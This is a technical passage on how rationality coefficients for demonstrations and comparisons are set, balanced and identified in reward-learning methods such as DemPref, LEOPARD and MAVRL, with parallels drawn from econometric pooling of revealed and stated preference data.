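The whole-trajectory and step-by-step models disagree when one action leaves more ways to continue than another. At a fork, for example, the left branch might be a corridor with a single route, worth 1, and the right branch an open room with a thousand routes, each worth 0. Under the whole-trajectory model with β = 2, the person goes left 0.7% of the time, because the left-hand route is one option among 1,001. Under the step-by-step model with the same β, the person goes left 88% of the time, because Q* depends only on the best continuation of each branch. A demonstration that goes left is therefore strong evidence about the reward under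 the first model and weak evidence under the second, even though the person, reward function and coefficient are the same.

When outcomes are not random, we can also write the whole-trajectory model as a series of steps. The value of each action is then (1/β) log Σ exp(β · r(ξ)), where the sum covers every trajectory that could follow the action. For the open room, this value is ln(1000)/2, or about 3.5, although no route through it is worth more than 0.

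In the step-by-step model, the effect of β_D also depends on how many decisions the designer assumes the person makes. Suppose a movement is two units better than its opposite, and this advantage is spread evenly over ten independent decisions. Each decision is then worth 0.2, so at β_D = 5 the demonstrator gets each one right 73% of the time. If the designer divides the same movement into a hundred decisions, each is worth 0.02 and the demonstrator gets each one right only 52.5% of the time. A designer who increases the robot's control rate tenfold would have to raise β_D from 5 to 50 to keep the modeled decisions equally reliable.

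### Total reward or average reward

Some methods score a trajectory by adding up the reward of every step, and others divide that total by the number of steps. For trajectories of equal length L, dividing the reward by L is the same as dividing β by L. If one ten-step clip is better than another by one unit in total, a person with β_C = 5 picks it 99.3% of the time under total reward but 62% of the time under average reward. With 32-step clips, the probability under average reward is 54%.

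When trajectory lengths vary, adjusting β cannot reconcile total reward with average reward. A ten-step trajectory earning 1 per step has a total of 10, while a thirty-step trajectory earning 0.5 per step has a total of 15. Total reward favours the longer trajectory and average reward favours the shorter one at every positive β.

Demonstrations usually cover a whole task, but comparisons often use short clips because people can judge them quickly. If a designer uses total reward for both, reward differences are larger between demonstrations because they are longer than clips. Averaging reward over the clips alone makes the differences between clips even smaller. In both cases, the same β does not describe the same sensitivity to reward.

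### Summing or averaging over the dataset

Averaging the log-likelihoods, as in the λ = 10 case of the two-option example, gives each source the same total weight. Collecting more comparisons then lowers the weight of each one and leaves their combined weight unchanged.

The demonstrations' weight also depends on whether their log-likelihood is averaged over whole demonstrations or single actions. Averaging over actions divides the weight by the demonstrations' length, so with 200-step demonstrations, a small difference in the code could change the balance two-hundredfold without changing β_D.

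### DemPref and the missing normaliser

Bıyık and colleagues call β_D a "temperature hyperparameter" and leave the normaliser out of DemPref's demonstration formula. The omission matters because DemPref compares different reward functions under one demonstration, and the normaliser differs between reward functions. It would be harmless if DemPref compared different demonstrations under one reward function, since they would share a normaliser.

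Suppose a person keeps a robot's gripper 0.2 metres above the table on average, while the average over all possible trajectories is 0.5 metres. Under the full formula, with w at zero, the demonstration's pull on the height weight is β_D × (0.2 − 0.5), so the learner starts to favour low positions. Without the normaliser, the pull is β_D × 0.2, so the learner starts to favour high positions. Also without the normaliser, a feature that is zero in the demonstration has no pull, so if the feature counts collisions, a person who avoids them all provides no evidence about them.

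The omission does much less damage if the designer measures each feature relative to its average, so that a typical trajectory scores zero. The pull on the height weight is then −0.3 β_D in both versions. The main part of the log-normaliser that DemPref still omits is half of β_D² times the variance of the reward across possible trajectories. If the reward has a standard deviation of 10, the missing term is 0.02 at β_D = 0.02 but 50 at β_D = 1. Apart from allowing for clumsy demonstrators, a small β_D may therefore be useful because it keeps the shortcut close to the full model.

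The published coefficients are hard to interpret as measurements of people. In the original version of DemPref, Palan lists 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons, after "minimal" tuning. The later version lists 0.02 and 1, which have the same one-to-fifty ratio but are five times smaller. This difference in scale matters because both versions limit the length of w. Both report the same results for the first simulated experiment, and it is unclear which pair of values produced them.

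Even the ratio is uncertain in the original, because Palan updates on comparisons using an approximation to the Bradley–Terry formula that omits the coefficient of 5. The approximation is min(1, exp(w · Δ)), where Δ is again the chosen trajectory's features minus the rejected one's. If the code follows the printed approximation, the ratio is one to ten. Under this approximation, a comparison also stops pulling on the learned reward as soon as that reward ranks the chosen trajectory higher, by however small a margin.

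Bıyık and colleagues raise β_D to 0.2 in an experiment on whether to collect demonstrations or comparisons first, because the simulated demonstration, the best of 500,000 trajectories, is free of human control errors. Under the full formula, someone with a coefficient of 0.2 would pick the best of 500,000 options about 0.0002% of the time if it led the rest by one unit. The value therefore makes little sense as a description of a perfect demonstrator, but it is easier to understand as a weight. For a demonstration whose feature vector has length 10, the most favoured reward function starts out 1.5 times as probable as its exact opposite at β_D = 0.02, and 55 times as probable at 0.2.

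Because β_D is only a multiplier here, three similar demonstrations at 0.02 have the same effect as one at 0.06. With the simulated arm, three poor demonstrations worked worse than one. A smaller β_D might therefore have prevented the harm without discarding any of them.

### LEOPARD and a changing choice set

LEOPARD, the algorithm that *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* introduces, keeps a normaliser but avoids summing over every possible trajectory. It treats a demonstration as better than anything the learning agent has done so far. In the simplest case, with unranked demonstrations, this gives

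P(ξ_D | r) = exp(β_D · r(ξ_D)) / [exp(β_D · r(ξ_D)) + Σ exp(β_D · r(ξ))],

where the sum runs over the agent's own trajectories. If the person also ranks the demonstrations, the lower-ranked ones join the sum. LEOPARD can learn from failed demonstrations in the same way, by treating the agent's trajectories as better than those.

The agent supplies the alternatives, so the choice set changes as the agent learns. Training alternates eight times between fitting the reward function and training the agent on it, and each round adds new trajectories to the pool. In a running task called Half Cheetah, the settings imply that the pool grows from about 220 trajectories in the first round to about 1,800 in the last. LEOPARD uses only a batch from the pool at each training step, so the batch size determines how many alternatives a demonstration has, but their quality still changes from round to round.

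Suppose a batch holds 32 agent trajectories and β_D is 1. Early in training, the learned reward might score the demonstration at 10 and the agent's random trajectories at 0. The model then gives the demonstration a probability of 99.9%, so the demonstration has almost no influence on the reward. Later, when the agent's trajectories score 9, the probability is 8%. The gap between the probability and 100%, which drives the demonstration's influence, has grown more than 600-fold even though β_D has not changed. The trajectories' features have probably also become more alike, which partly offsets this growth.

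Counting demonstrations as better than the agent's trajectories can be useful, because the demonstrations continue to shape the reward as the agent improves. But this relies on the demonstrations staying better than the agent. If the agent overtakes a person who struggles with the controls, LEOPARD still counts the person's attempt as the better one and lowers the reward for the agent's better behaviour. The opposite problem did arise in testing, on a task called Cliff Walking. The agent's trajectories could easily be as bad as the failed demonstrations, so the researchers stopped assuming that the agent's were better.

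The formula allows a separate β for each item of feedback. The paper's rule that feedback of one type from one source should share a coefficient does not determine the ratio between the demonstration coefficient, β_D, and the comparison coefficient, β_C. The paper's table of settings for each task lists no β values. The simulated comparisons come from a logistic function of the reward difference with no multiplier, so their true β_C is 1. The demonstrations come from agents trained on the true reward, with the best few selected, and no particular β_D describes that process.

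If both coefficients are 1, trajectory length makes the sources very unequal. LEOPARD uses total reward, and in Half Cheetah a demonstration lasts 1,000 steps while a compared clip lasts 32. If a reward function favours the better behaviour by 0.01 per step, the difference over a whole demonstration is 10, and the odds favouring the demonstration over a single agent trajectory are about 22,000 to 1. Over a clip the difference is 0.32, and the model gives only a 58% probability that the person chooses correctly. A tiny difference per step is therefore enough to fit the demonstrations, but fitting the comparisons takes a larger one.

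*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* also reports that badly fitted demonstrations produce much higher losses than badly fitted comparisons, partly because demonstrations are longer, but that the reward function can separate demonstrations from the agent's behaviour much more easily. The paper's method, LEOPARD, therefore stops fitting the reward function when the total loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row, rather than after a fixed number of training steps. The balance between demonstrations and comparisons therefore also depends on when fitting stops.

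LEOPARD's adjustment for dataset size leaves most sources with about the weight they would have in a plain sum of the losses. It divides each source's loss by the number of trajectory steps in the batch, then multiplies it by that source's share of the steps in the full data. With 10 demonstrations and 100 comparisons in Half Cheetah, the demonstrations' share would be 76% and the comparisons' share 24%, but the division and multiplication largely cancel. The main exception is the pool of agent trajectories, whose weight LEOPARD ties to that of another source because the agent can generate any number of them.

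The experiments varied the mix of demonstrations and comparisons but kept the coefficients fixed. Replacing half of the demonstrations with comparisons lowered the final score in a lunar-landing task from −34 to −140. The score rose from 5,020 to 5,650 in Half Cheetah and from 580 to 670 in Cliff Walking, and fell from 3,000 to 2,630 in Ant, a walking task, but these three changes were within the noise. A different ratio β_D/β_C might have changed any of these results.

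### MAVRL and the claim of no manual balancing

Baur and colleagues argue that their method, MAVRL, removes the need to decide how much each source should count. They give the example of a learner with one demonstration, 25 comparisons and known noise parameters. A designer who trains on a weighted sum of two losses, or averages two separately trained reward functions, has to choose the weights arbitrarily. MAVRL uses the joint likelihood instead, which needs no such weights.

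They also anticipate the objection that β is still there. They reply that noise parameters describe how annotators behave, rest on established models of human feedback, and could be inferred.

If the likelihoods are right, multiplying them is the correct way to combine the data, and any additional weight would need a justification. But the example assumes that the noise parameters are known, which is true in the experiments only because the researchers simulate the annotators. The values they chose look similar, but the comparison coefficient multiplies average reward per step, while the demonstration coefficient multiplies Q*, a discounted total.

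| | Gridworlds | Acrobot and CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated β_C, for average reward | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steps in each compared segment | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| Equivalent β_C, for total reward | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stated β_D, for Q* | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| β_D divided by equivalent β_C | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Comparisons per demonstration in the data | 64 | 64 | 8 |

Outside the gridworlds, in simulated balancing and swinging tasks such as CartPole and Acrobot, the two stated coefficients are equal, yet one unit of total reward affects a demonstrator's action about 32 times as strongly as an annotator's answer. In the gridworlds, a simulated annotator picks a segment with one more unit of total reward 62% of the time, while a simulated demonstrator with five possible actions picks one that is a unit better than the rest 99.98% of the time. These probabilities accurately describe how the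 simulated annotator and demonstrator behave, so the learner is right to rely on them. With real people, someone would have to find out what the ratio is, and the value they chose would act much like a loss weight.

The averages in the printed objective are harder to defend because they do not describe annotators. They give the single demonstration in a gridworld as much weight as 64 comparisons, and each demonstration in LunarLander as much weight as eight.

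The printed algorithm differs slightly because it sums the log-likelihoods of a small batch from each source. If a batch holds 32 of the 64 comparisons and the single demonstration appears in every batch, the demonstration counts twice as much as each comparison. Its effective weight then depends on the batch size, which the researchers tuned. Filling the demonstration batch with copies of the demonstration would bring the factor back to 64.

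MAVRL also contains a less obvious weight, λ_TD. One neural network estimates the reward of each step and another estimates Q*. Comparisons affect the reward network directly, while the demonstration formula uses only the Q* network. λ_TD multiplies a separate term in the objective that keeps the two networks consistent, so it controls how strongly demonstrations affect the learned reward. Comparisons do not depend on it in this way. At λ_TD = 0, demonstrations would have no effect on the learned reward, and Baur and colleagues note that demonstrations need a non-zero value. They describe λ_TD as a regularisation setting, however, and report stable results over a broad range. They searched for its value between 0.001 and 2, separately for each task and each combination of feedback types.

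Comparing MAVRL with the simpler method of averaging separately trained reward functions does not test the claim about balancing. Averaging scored 55 in one gridworld and 60 in LunarLander, on a scale where 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward. MAVRL with all four feedback types scored 100 and 93.5. This is good evidence for learning one reward function jointly, but the relevant comparison for balancing would have been a joint method with tuned loss weights.

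The LunarLander results also give some reason to doubt that the balance was right. Demonstrations alone scored 115.7, so adding comparisons, ratings and stop signals to the same number of demonstrations made the result worse. With correct likelihoods and exact inference, extra data should help on average. In another experiment, an automated search divided 256 items among the four types and reached 112.4 with less than a third of the data. The smaller budgets did hurt in the gridworlds, and the search result may partly reflect luck, since the search kept the best of at least 125 trials. But choosing how many items of each type to use also balances the sources, and the search scored each trial by the true reward, which nobody has when the annotators are real people.

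## When data can reveal the coefficients

Observing people's choices is often not enough to determine a rationality coefficient, however much data the designer collects. Data from a single source cannot determine that source's coefficient unless something else fixes the scale of the reward, as when the designer tells people which reward to pursue. Demonstrations and comparisons together can determine the ratio β_D/β_C, but only if both depend on some common part of the reward. Otherwise the designer has to assume a ratio, and that assumption determines how the learned reward trades one feature against another.

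### One source on its own

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, assuming the model is correct. The coefficient β is not identifiable because choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward. For any positive k, a person with coefficient kβ and reward function r/k has the same choice probabilities as a person with β and r, so we can't distinguish them from any record of their choices.

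The product itself is identifiable. Dividing the probability of option a by the probability of option b cancels the normaliser, and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(a) / P(b)] = β · [r(a) − r(b)].

Unlimited choices between a and b determine the log-odds of choosing a, which equal β times the reward gap. With a linear reward, they determine β · w for every feature that varies independently among the options. If someone picks the option with one more unit of a feature 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2. That person could be careful with a mild preference (β = 4, w = 0.5) or careless with a strong one (β = 0.5, w = 4).

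Economists have the same problem with models of consumer choice. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, point out that infinitely many combinations of tastes and noise produce the same choice probabilities. Economists usually deal with this by setting the coefficient to 1. EPFL's lecture slides *Logit with multiple alternatives* do this too, but warn students that a parameter they can't identify still exists.

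Setting β to 1 is harmless when one source supplies all the data and the designer only wants to rank behaviours, because w and 4w rank them identically. It can matter when the designer adds rewards from different sources. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) estimates people's private costs, such as the cost of running the heating at another time, from their comparisons, and then looks for the allocation with the lowest total cost. A footnote assumes that each person's coefficient is known and sets them all to 1 "without loss of generality". That is correct if the planner knows the coefficients and can divide them out. Otherwise each person's estimated costs are the true costs multiplied by that person's β, and someone who answers twice as consistently counts double in the total.

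Fixing the size of the reward makes β identifiable from one source. Suppose the choices give β · w = (3, 4) and the designer requires w to have length 1. Then β must be 5 and w must be (0.6, 0.8). But this value of β depends on the designer's units. If the first feature is a distance in metres and the designer switches to centimetres, the product becomes (0.03, 4) and β drops to about 4, although the person and the choices are the same. Fixing the length also doesn't separate carelessness from indifference, because a careful person who cares little about any of the features gets a low β too.

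Helveston and colleagues instead fix the weight on price. The other weights are then sums of money, and the remaining multiplier measures how strongly choices respond to one unit of currency. This is easier to interpret, but it only works if prices vary among the options. Landolt and colleagues include payments in their choice model, which could have served as the prices, but during learning they keep the payments at zero or equal for both options.

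### Two sources that overlap

Now suppose that people both demonstrate and compare trajectories A and B, and that the same reward governs both activities. Dividing one set of log-odds by the other gives

(log-odds of A over B in demonstrations) / (log-odds of A over B in comparisons) = β_D [r(A) − r(B)] / (β_C [r(A) − r(B)]) = β_D/β_C.

The unknown reward gap cancels, provided it isn't zero. The data still don't identify the individual coefficients, so the designer can set β_C to 1 and estimate β_D relative to it.

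In the earlier example with two trajectories, nine of 10 demonstrations and 60 of 100 comparisons favoured A. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so the estimated ratio is 5.42. This estimate is very rough, with a likelihood-based 95% interval from about 1.1 to about 240, because the calculation divides by the comparisons' log-odds, which are close to zero. The estimate also depends on the assumed choice set, and rises to 22 when the set includes the 998 extra bad trajectories from the earlier variant.

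At this ratio, the joint fit is the same as it would be without the demonstrations, as the earlier table showed. The demonstrations only help estimate their own coefficient and contribute nothing to the reward estimate.

With more than one shared feature, the data can also test whether demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same reward. If there are K shared features, each source supplies K products of a coefficient and a weight, for 2K numbers in total. The unknowns are the K weights and the ratio of the two coefficients, so K − 1 numbers are left over. These let the demonstrations improve the estimated weights and make the test possible. If the products are (4, 2) for demonstrations and (2, 1) for comparisons, a ratio of 2 explains both features. If they are (4, 2) and (1, 2), no single ratio explains both, and the assumption of a shared reward must be wrong. *Uses of the Logit Scaling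 Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* (Bradley and Daly, 1992) gives two shared parameters as the minimum for estimating a relative scale. Strictly, one is enough to estimate the ratio, but it doesn't allow the test.

### Two sources with nothing in common

Suppose instead that the demonstrated options differ only in feature 1 and the compared options only in feature 2. Unlimited data give β_D w₁ = 2 and β_C w₂ = 1. Dividing one by the other gives

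w₁/w₂ = 2 × β_C/β_D.

The data do not determine the ratio of the coefficients, and the trade-off between the features changes with that ratio. The table sets β_C to 1. Its last column shows how often a person would choose one unit of feature 1 over one unit of feature 2, a comparison that is not in the data.

| Assumed β_D/β_C | Implied w₁ : w₂ | Better option chosen in demonstrations | Better option chosen in comparisons | Feature 1 chosen over feature 2 |
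|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 : 1 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 1 : 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 : 2 | 88% | 73% | 38% |

If the coefficients are equal, feature 1 is twice as important as feature 2, but if β_D is four times β_C, it is half as important. Both versions fit the existing data perfectly and would also fit any new data of the same two kinds, so testing the model on held-out data cannot expose a wrong ratio. The delivery robot in the earlier example had this problem because only demonstrations gave information about quietness and only comparisons gave information about speed.

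Fixing the length of w at 1 doesn't help either, because infinitely many pairs of coefficients satisfy the added condition 4/β_D² + 1/β_C² = 1. A Bayesian designer could put a prior on the coefficients and get a definite-looking belief about the trade-off, but even with a million demonstrations, the spread of that belief would come from the prior.

This differs from the ambiguity that reward-learning theory usually studies. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define the feasible set of a piece of feedback as all the reward functions consistent with it. Combining several pieces of feedback intersects their feasible sets, which can only narrow the possibilities. Their formulas for noisy demonstrations and comparisons take the noise level as given. In the two-feature example, the intersection is the single point (2, 1) if β_D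 is assumed to be 1 and (0.5, 1) if it is assumed to be 4, so the reward appears fully identified either way. If the sources had overlapped, a wrong ratio would have left the intersection empty, and the designer would have known that something was wrong.

The data can reveal the ratio β_D/β_C if they include answers to the question in the table's last column. If the ratio is either 1 or 4, about a dozen answers would on average favour the right value by 20 to 1. A third kind of feedback can also reveal the ratio if it overlaps with demonstrations and with comparisons, because β_D/β_C is then the product of two ratios that the data identify.

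### How econometricians estimate the ratio

Transport researchers worked on this problem around 1990 with two kinds of data. Revealed-preference data record what people did, such as which train they took or which car they bought. Stated-preference data record what people say they would choose among hypothetical options. Purchases cost real money, but they cover only existing products, and attributes such as size and price tend to rise together. A survey can vary each attribute separately and include products not yet on sale, but people may answer differently when nothing is at stake.

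The standard logit model is the Boltzmann formula with random Gumbel errors. Economists call the reward "utility" and the coefficient the "scale", which is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the error. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that they were generally overlooking this relationship. If two groups have identical tastes but one answers more noisily, the noisier group's estimated taste weights will all be smaller, and a researcher who compares the weights directly will see a difference in taste that doesn't exist.

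Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa combined the two kinds of data in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), a study of how commuters choose to travel. They found that stated intentions help predict behaviour if the model corrects for biases and errors in those statements. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada set out the joint likelihood in detail in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*. The procedure, with the test that became standard, is as follows.

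1. Set the scale of the revealed-preference data to 1. The choice of reference is a convention, and researchers pick actual behaviour because that is what they want to forecast.
2. Give each attribute that appears in both data sets a single taste weight. Attributes that appear in only one data set get their own weights, as do any biases specific to the survey.
3. Multiply the whole utility in the survey model by an unknown scale μ. Search for the taste weights and the μ that together maximise the sum of the two log-likelihoods. In the notation used for reward learning, μ is the survey's β divided by the β of actual behaviour.
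4. Fit each data set separately as well, with no shared weights, and calculate 2 × [(L_R + L_S) − L_P]. Here L_R and L_S are the separate log-likelihoods for revealed and stated preferences, and L_P is the joint one. If tastes are equal up to scale, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of shared weights.
5. If the statistic is too large to be chance, give separate weights to the attributes that disagree and repeat. Once the shared tastes pass, a similar test can show whether μ differs from 1.

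The test for whether tastes are the same should come before the test for whether μ equals 1. If tastes differ, no single number converts one set of weights into the other, so the second test has no clear meaning.

Ordinary logit software could not carry out the third step, because μ multiplies the taste weights. Morikawa and colleagues describe a workaround in which the researcher fits the survey data alone, uses the result to give every real-world option a score, and enters that score as a single variable in the model of actual behaviour. The score's coefficient estimates 1/μ. Multiplying the survey data by the estimated μ puts both data sets on the same scale, so the software can fit them together. The workaround uses the data less efficiently than estimating everything at once.

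### Car buyers in California

*Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) applied joint estimation to cars. In a 1993 survey, 4,656 households chose among six hypothetical vehicles that differed in fuel, body type, price and other attributes. About 15 months later, the researchers asked a sample of households what vehicles they had bought since, and got usable data on 607 purchases. They treated each purchase as a choice among 689 types of vehicle.

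The table gives the weights from each data set alone. If tastes are equal up to scale, the last column should be constant apart from sampling error.

| Attribute | Survey | Purchases | Survey / purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, adjusted for income | −0.184 | −0.337 | 0.55 |
| Operating cost | −0.076 | −0.193 | 0.39 |
| Acceleration time | −0.064 | −0.329 | 0.19 |
| Top speed | 0.262 | 1.249 | 0.21 |
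| Range | 0.493 | 2.482 | 0.20 |
| Range squared | −0.034 | −0.254 | 0.13 |
| Pollution | −0.302 | 0.399 | −0.76 |

Pollution cannot fit the pattern, because its weight has opposite signs in the two data sets and multiplying by a positive scale cannot change a sign. Brownstone and colleagues doubt that buyers really prefer dirtier cars, because older cars pollute more and emissions in the purchase data follow a vehicle's age so closely that the model can hardly separate the two. They used separate weights in the two data sets for pollution and for body types.

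Brownstone and colleagues pooled the other six attributes and estimated a survey scale of 0.45, which means the random error in survey answers has a standard deviation about 2.2 times that in purchases. A difference between two cars that would lead 73% of buyers to pick the better one would lead only 61% of survey respondents to do so. The printed log-likelihoods give a test statistic of 6.24 with five degrees of freedom, below the 5% threshold of 11.07, so the test doesn't reject equal tastes up to scale. However, the test is easy to pass because the purchases determine only the weights on price and operating cost with any accuracy. Brownstone and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly why pooling was possible.

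The scale matters most for attributes that only one data set contains. Only the survey varied the share of stations able to refuel a vehicle, and only the purchases included imported makes. The weight on station availability is 0.309 in the survey alone. In the joint model, which puts all weights on the scale of actual purchases, it is 0.682, close to 0.309 divided by the estimated scale of 0.45. This adjustment more than doubles the importance of refuelling stations relative to, for example, whether a car is imported. Station availability and imports are like features 1 and 2 in the earlier table, except that price and operating cost connect the two data sets.

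The estimate of 0.45 depends on the choice of model. A plain logit model assumes that everyone has the same tastes, so if some households love electric cars and others hate them, it treats the disagreement as noise. Brownstone and colleagues also fitted a mixed logit model, in which tastes for each fuel and for operating cost vary between households. It fitted much better, and the survey scale rose to 1.63. With a standard error of about 0.43, this is not clearly different from 1, but it no longer suggests that survey answers are noisier. A reward learner that pools comparisons from many annotators could make the same mistake and estimate a low β_C because the annotators disagree with each other, even though each one is quite consistent.

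### Weaknesses of the test

The rail study by Morikawa and colleagues shows why an estimated scale should be reported with a test of equal tastes. They asked travellers between two Japanese districts how they would respond to better trains, and estimated a μ of 1.33, not significantly different from 1. They don't report the test, but their log-likelihoods give a statistic of 14.3 with three degrees of freedom, well above the 5% threshold of 7.8. The disagreement is clearer in the value of an hour on a business trip, which is about 1,500 yen in the actual trips and 400 yen in the survey. Each figure is a ratio of two weights from a single data set, so the scale cancels and cannot explain the difference. The test statistic may be somewhat inflated, because the model treats each person's several survey answers as independent. Even so, 1.33 looks more like a compromise between two sets of tastes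 than a measure of noise.

Passing the test doesn't prove that tastes are equal. In simulations, Helveston and colleagues biased the weights estimated from real-world data by omitting a variable, such as a car's styling, that affects both its price and its appeal. If people also answer surveys differently from how they buy, and this shifts the survey weights in the same direction by a similar amount, both data sets give similar wrong weights and the test doesn't detect the error. The test can also wrongly reject a model when the real-world data cover only a few choice sets. Demonstrations often have this weakness, because a laboratory may collect all of them in one room with one task.

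The scale can also change within one source. In a Dutch rail survey that Bradley and Daly analysed, 234 people each answered about 13 comparisons between train services. The first question was a warm-up with an obvious answer. Relative to the second answer, the scale was about 0.7 by the eighth and 0.37 by the twelfth, so people apparently answered less carefully as they tired. This is a reason to doubt the earlier advice from *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that comparisons from one person should share a coefficient.

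Bradley and Daly also found that ignoring such changes can distort the taste weights. In a Stockholm study, about 300 bus commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service, and the lower ranks were much noisier than the top ones. Having to change buses counted 0.59 times as much as a 20% fare rise when the model used one scale for all ranks, and 1.07 times as much when each rank had its own scale. When Bradley and Daly simulated rankings with constant noise, the estimated scales stayed close to 1, so the method of analysis had not created the pattern. But letting tastes vary by rank improved the fit again, so noise was only part of the explanation.

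### From cars to trajectories

Most of this procedure applies to reward learning. A designer can set β_C to 1, estimate β_D together with the reward, and test whether demonstrations and comparisons imply the same reward up to scale. The test is useful because the assumption of a shared reward is often doubtful. For instance, people who want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do will demonstrate one reward and express another in comparisons. If people's errors are systematic, the apparent ratio of β_D to β_C may also differ from feature to feature.

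Choice sets are harder to handle. Brownstone and colleagues had 689 types of vehicle but used only 28 options for each purchase, which is legitimate in a plain logit model because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Simple random samples worked badly, however. New cars made up 46% of purchases but only 52 of the 689 types, so a typical sample contained one or two of them, and the model greatly overestimated how much people value newness. The researchers solved this by drawing seven vehicles from each of four age groups. The problem is more extreme for trajectories, because a robot's random movements are nearly all useless and people's demonstrations are mostly competent. A designer who approximates the normaliser with random trajectories may conclude that people strongly value whatever feature separates purposeful movement from random movement. Sampling trajectories by quality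 would be the natural counterpart of sampling vehicles by age, but it requires some idea of the reward in advance.

Planning has no counterpart in the car study. The attributes of a car are the same whatever the buyer's tastes, but the long-run value of a robot's action depends on the reward of everything that follows. In the step-by-step model, the designer has to solve the planning problem again for every candidate reward. The ratio is still identifiable in principle. In any state,

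log P(best action) − log P(action a) = β_D × [Q*(best action) − Q*(a)].

If outcomes are not random and later rewards are not discounted, adding up these differences along a trajectory gives β_D times its total shortfall from the best trajectory. Comparing complete trajectories from the same starting point gives β_C times the difference between their shortfalls, so division gives the ratio of β_D to β_C, as before. Suppose the only possible mistake is a detour that reduces total reward by one unit. If demonstrators avoid it 95% of the time and people comparing the two routes choose the direct one 73% of the time, the log-odds give β_D ≈ 2.94 and β_C ≈ 1, so β_D is about three times β_C.

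The calculation assumes that people plan as the model does. Suppose demonstrators discount future rewards by 10% per step but the model discounts them by only 1%. A reward ten steps away is worth 35% of its value to the demonstrators and 90% in the model. If the shared feature's reward comes ten steps later, the estimated β_D will be 39% of its true value. A feature that only demonstrations inform, and whose reward is immediate, will then get a weight about 2.6 times too large.

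Overlap is also harder to recognise when a neural network represents the reward, because there is no list of attributes to check. If demonstrations are informative mainly along the expert's path, as in the MAVRL gridworlds, and people only compare trajectories from elsewhere, the two sources may train the same network but provide almost no information about the ratio. Designers of reward-learning systems have an advantage over economists who study past purchases, because they usually decide what people compare. They can include pairs of trajectories that pass through the demonstrated region, or that trade a feature seen in the demonstrations against one seen only in comparisons.

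## Ways of estimating and tuning the coefficients

Designers control what people are asked to do, so they can estimate β_D and β_C in ways that economists who study past purchases cannot. They can tell people which reward to pursue, repeat a question, or keep updating an estimate while someone works. Each method replaces a guess about β with another assumption.

### Calibration with a known reward

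The most direct method removes the unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues show people a reward function r′, ask for feedback as if that reward were their own, and find the coefficient that makes the feedback most probable. For choices c₁, …, c_n from choice sets C₁, …, C_n, the estimate is the β that maximises

Σᵢ [β · r′(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β · r′(c))],

where the inner sum runs over the options c in Cᵢ. Only β is unknown. Setting the derivative to zero gives

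Σᵢ r′(cᵢ) = Σᵢ (expected reward of a choice from Cᵢ at β).

The estimate is therefore the β at which a Boltzmann-rational person would, on average, earn what the real person earned. Expected reward rises with β, so only one β fits. If people choosing among the earlier routes worth 2, 1 and 0 earn 1.58 on average, the estimate is 1. If they always choose the best route, no finite β fits. Estimating β from demonstrations takes more work because the long-run values of actions in the step-by-step model also depend on β, so the designer has to redo the planning for each β tried.

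In the simulations, each person gave five responses to each of four randomly chosen calibration rewards. The average error in the fitted coefficient was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops.

The error of 0.06 for comparisons looks too small for 20 answers. One comparison provides at most 0.44 units of information about scale, so 20 provide at most 8.8, and the standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least 1/√8.8, or about 34% of β. An error of 0.06 would be typical only if β were around 0.2. At β = 1, a standard error of 0.06 would require more than 600 comparisons, even with ideal reward gaps. Ghosal and colleagues don't state which values of β their averages cover, so the errors are hard to interpret. Demonstrations are easier to calibrate because each contains many choices. In Ghosal and colleagues' user study, 20 demonstrations of up to 25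 moves each could contain 500 choices.

That study had seven participants, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth from the person's feedback. This tests whether a coefficient carries over between assigned rewards, but not to a reward that people already have.

### Assigned rewards and people's own

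Calibration probably gives too high a β_C for ordinary use. In the comparison task, participants saw the reward for each colour of tile and the number of steps each trajectory spent on each colour. They also had unlimited time, so they could calculate which trajectory was better. People have no such figures for their own preferences about how a robot should move.

The demonstrations were hard for a different reason. The interface ran at six steps per second, and the agent kept sliding in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing, which would cause mistakes whatever the reward was. If calibration makes comparisons unrealistically easy but leaves demonstrations about as hard as usual, it underestimates β_D/β_C and gives demonstrations too little influence.

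A calibrated β is also hard to apply to people's own rewards, because it measures sensitivity to one unit of the assigned reward and people's own rewards have no known unit. Ghosal and colleagues scale every reward function to length 1, which assumes that people care about their own reward as much as the assigned one. The ratio β_D/β_C doesn't need this assumption because the unit cancels, so it is the part of the calibration most likely to carry over to people's own rewards.

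Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a designer can "incept" a reward into someone's head. They chose the method for its simplicity and cite a driving-simulator study in which a similar calibration worked well.

Paying people could make the assigned reward real, and Landolt and colleagues describe in an appendix how to estimate β this way. The planner first estimates a person's costs multiplied by the unknown β, then offers a choice between two options with the same allocation but payments that differ by Δp. The person picks the higher payment with probability σ(β · Δp). Someone who does so 88% of the time when Δp = 1 has a β of about 2, and dividing the scaled costs by 2 gives the costs in money. The error bound for the costs is proportional to 1/β, so costs are hardest to estimate for careless people, who have a low β.

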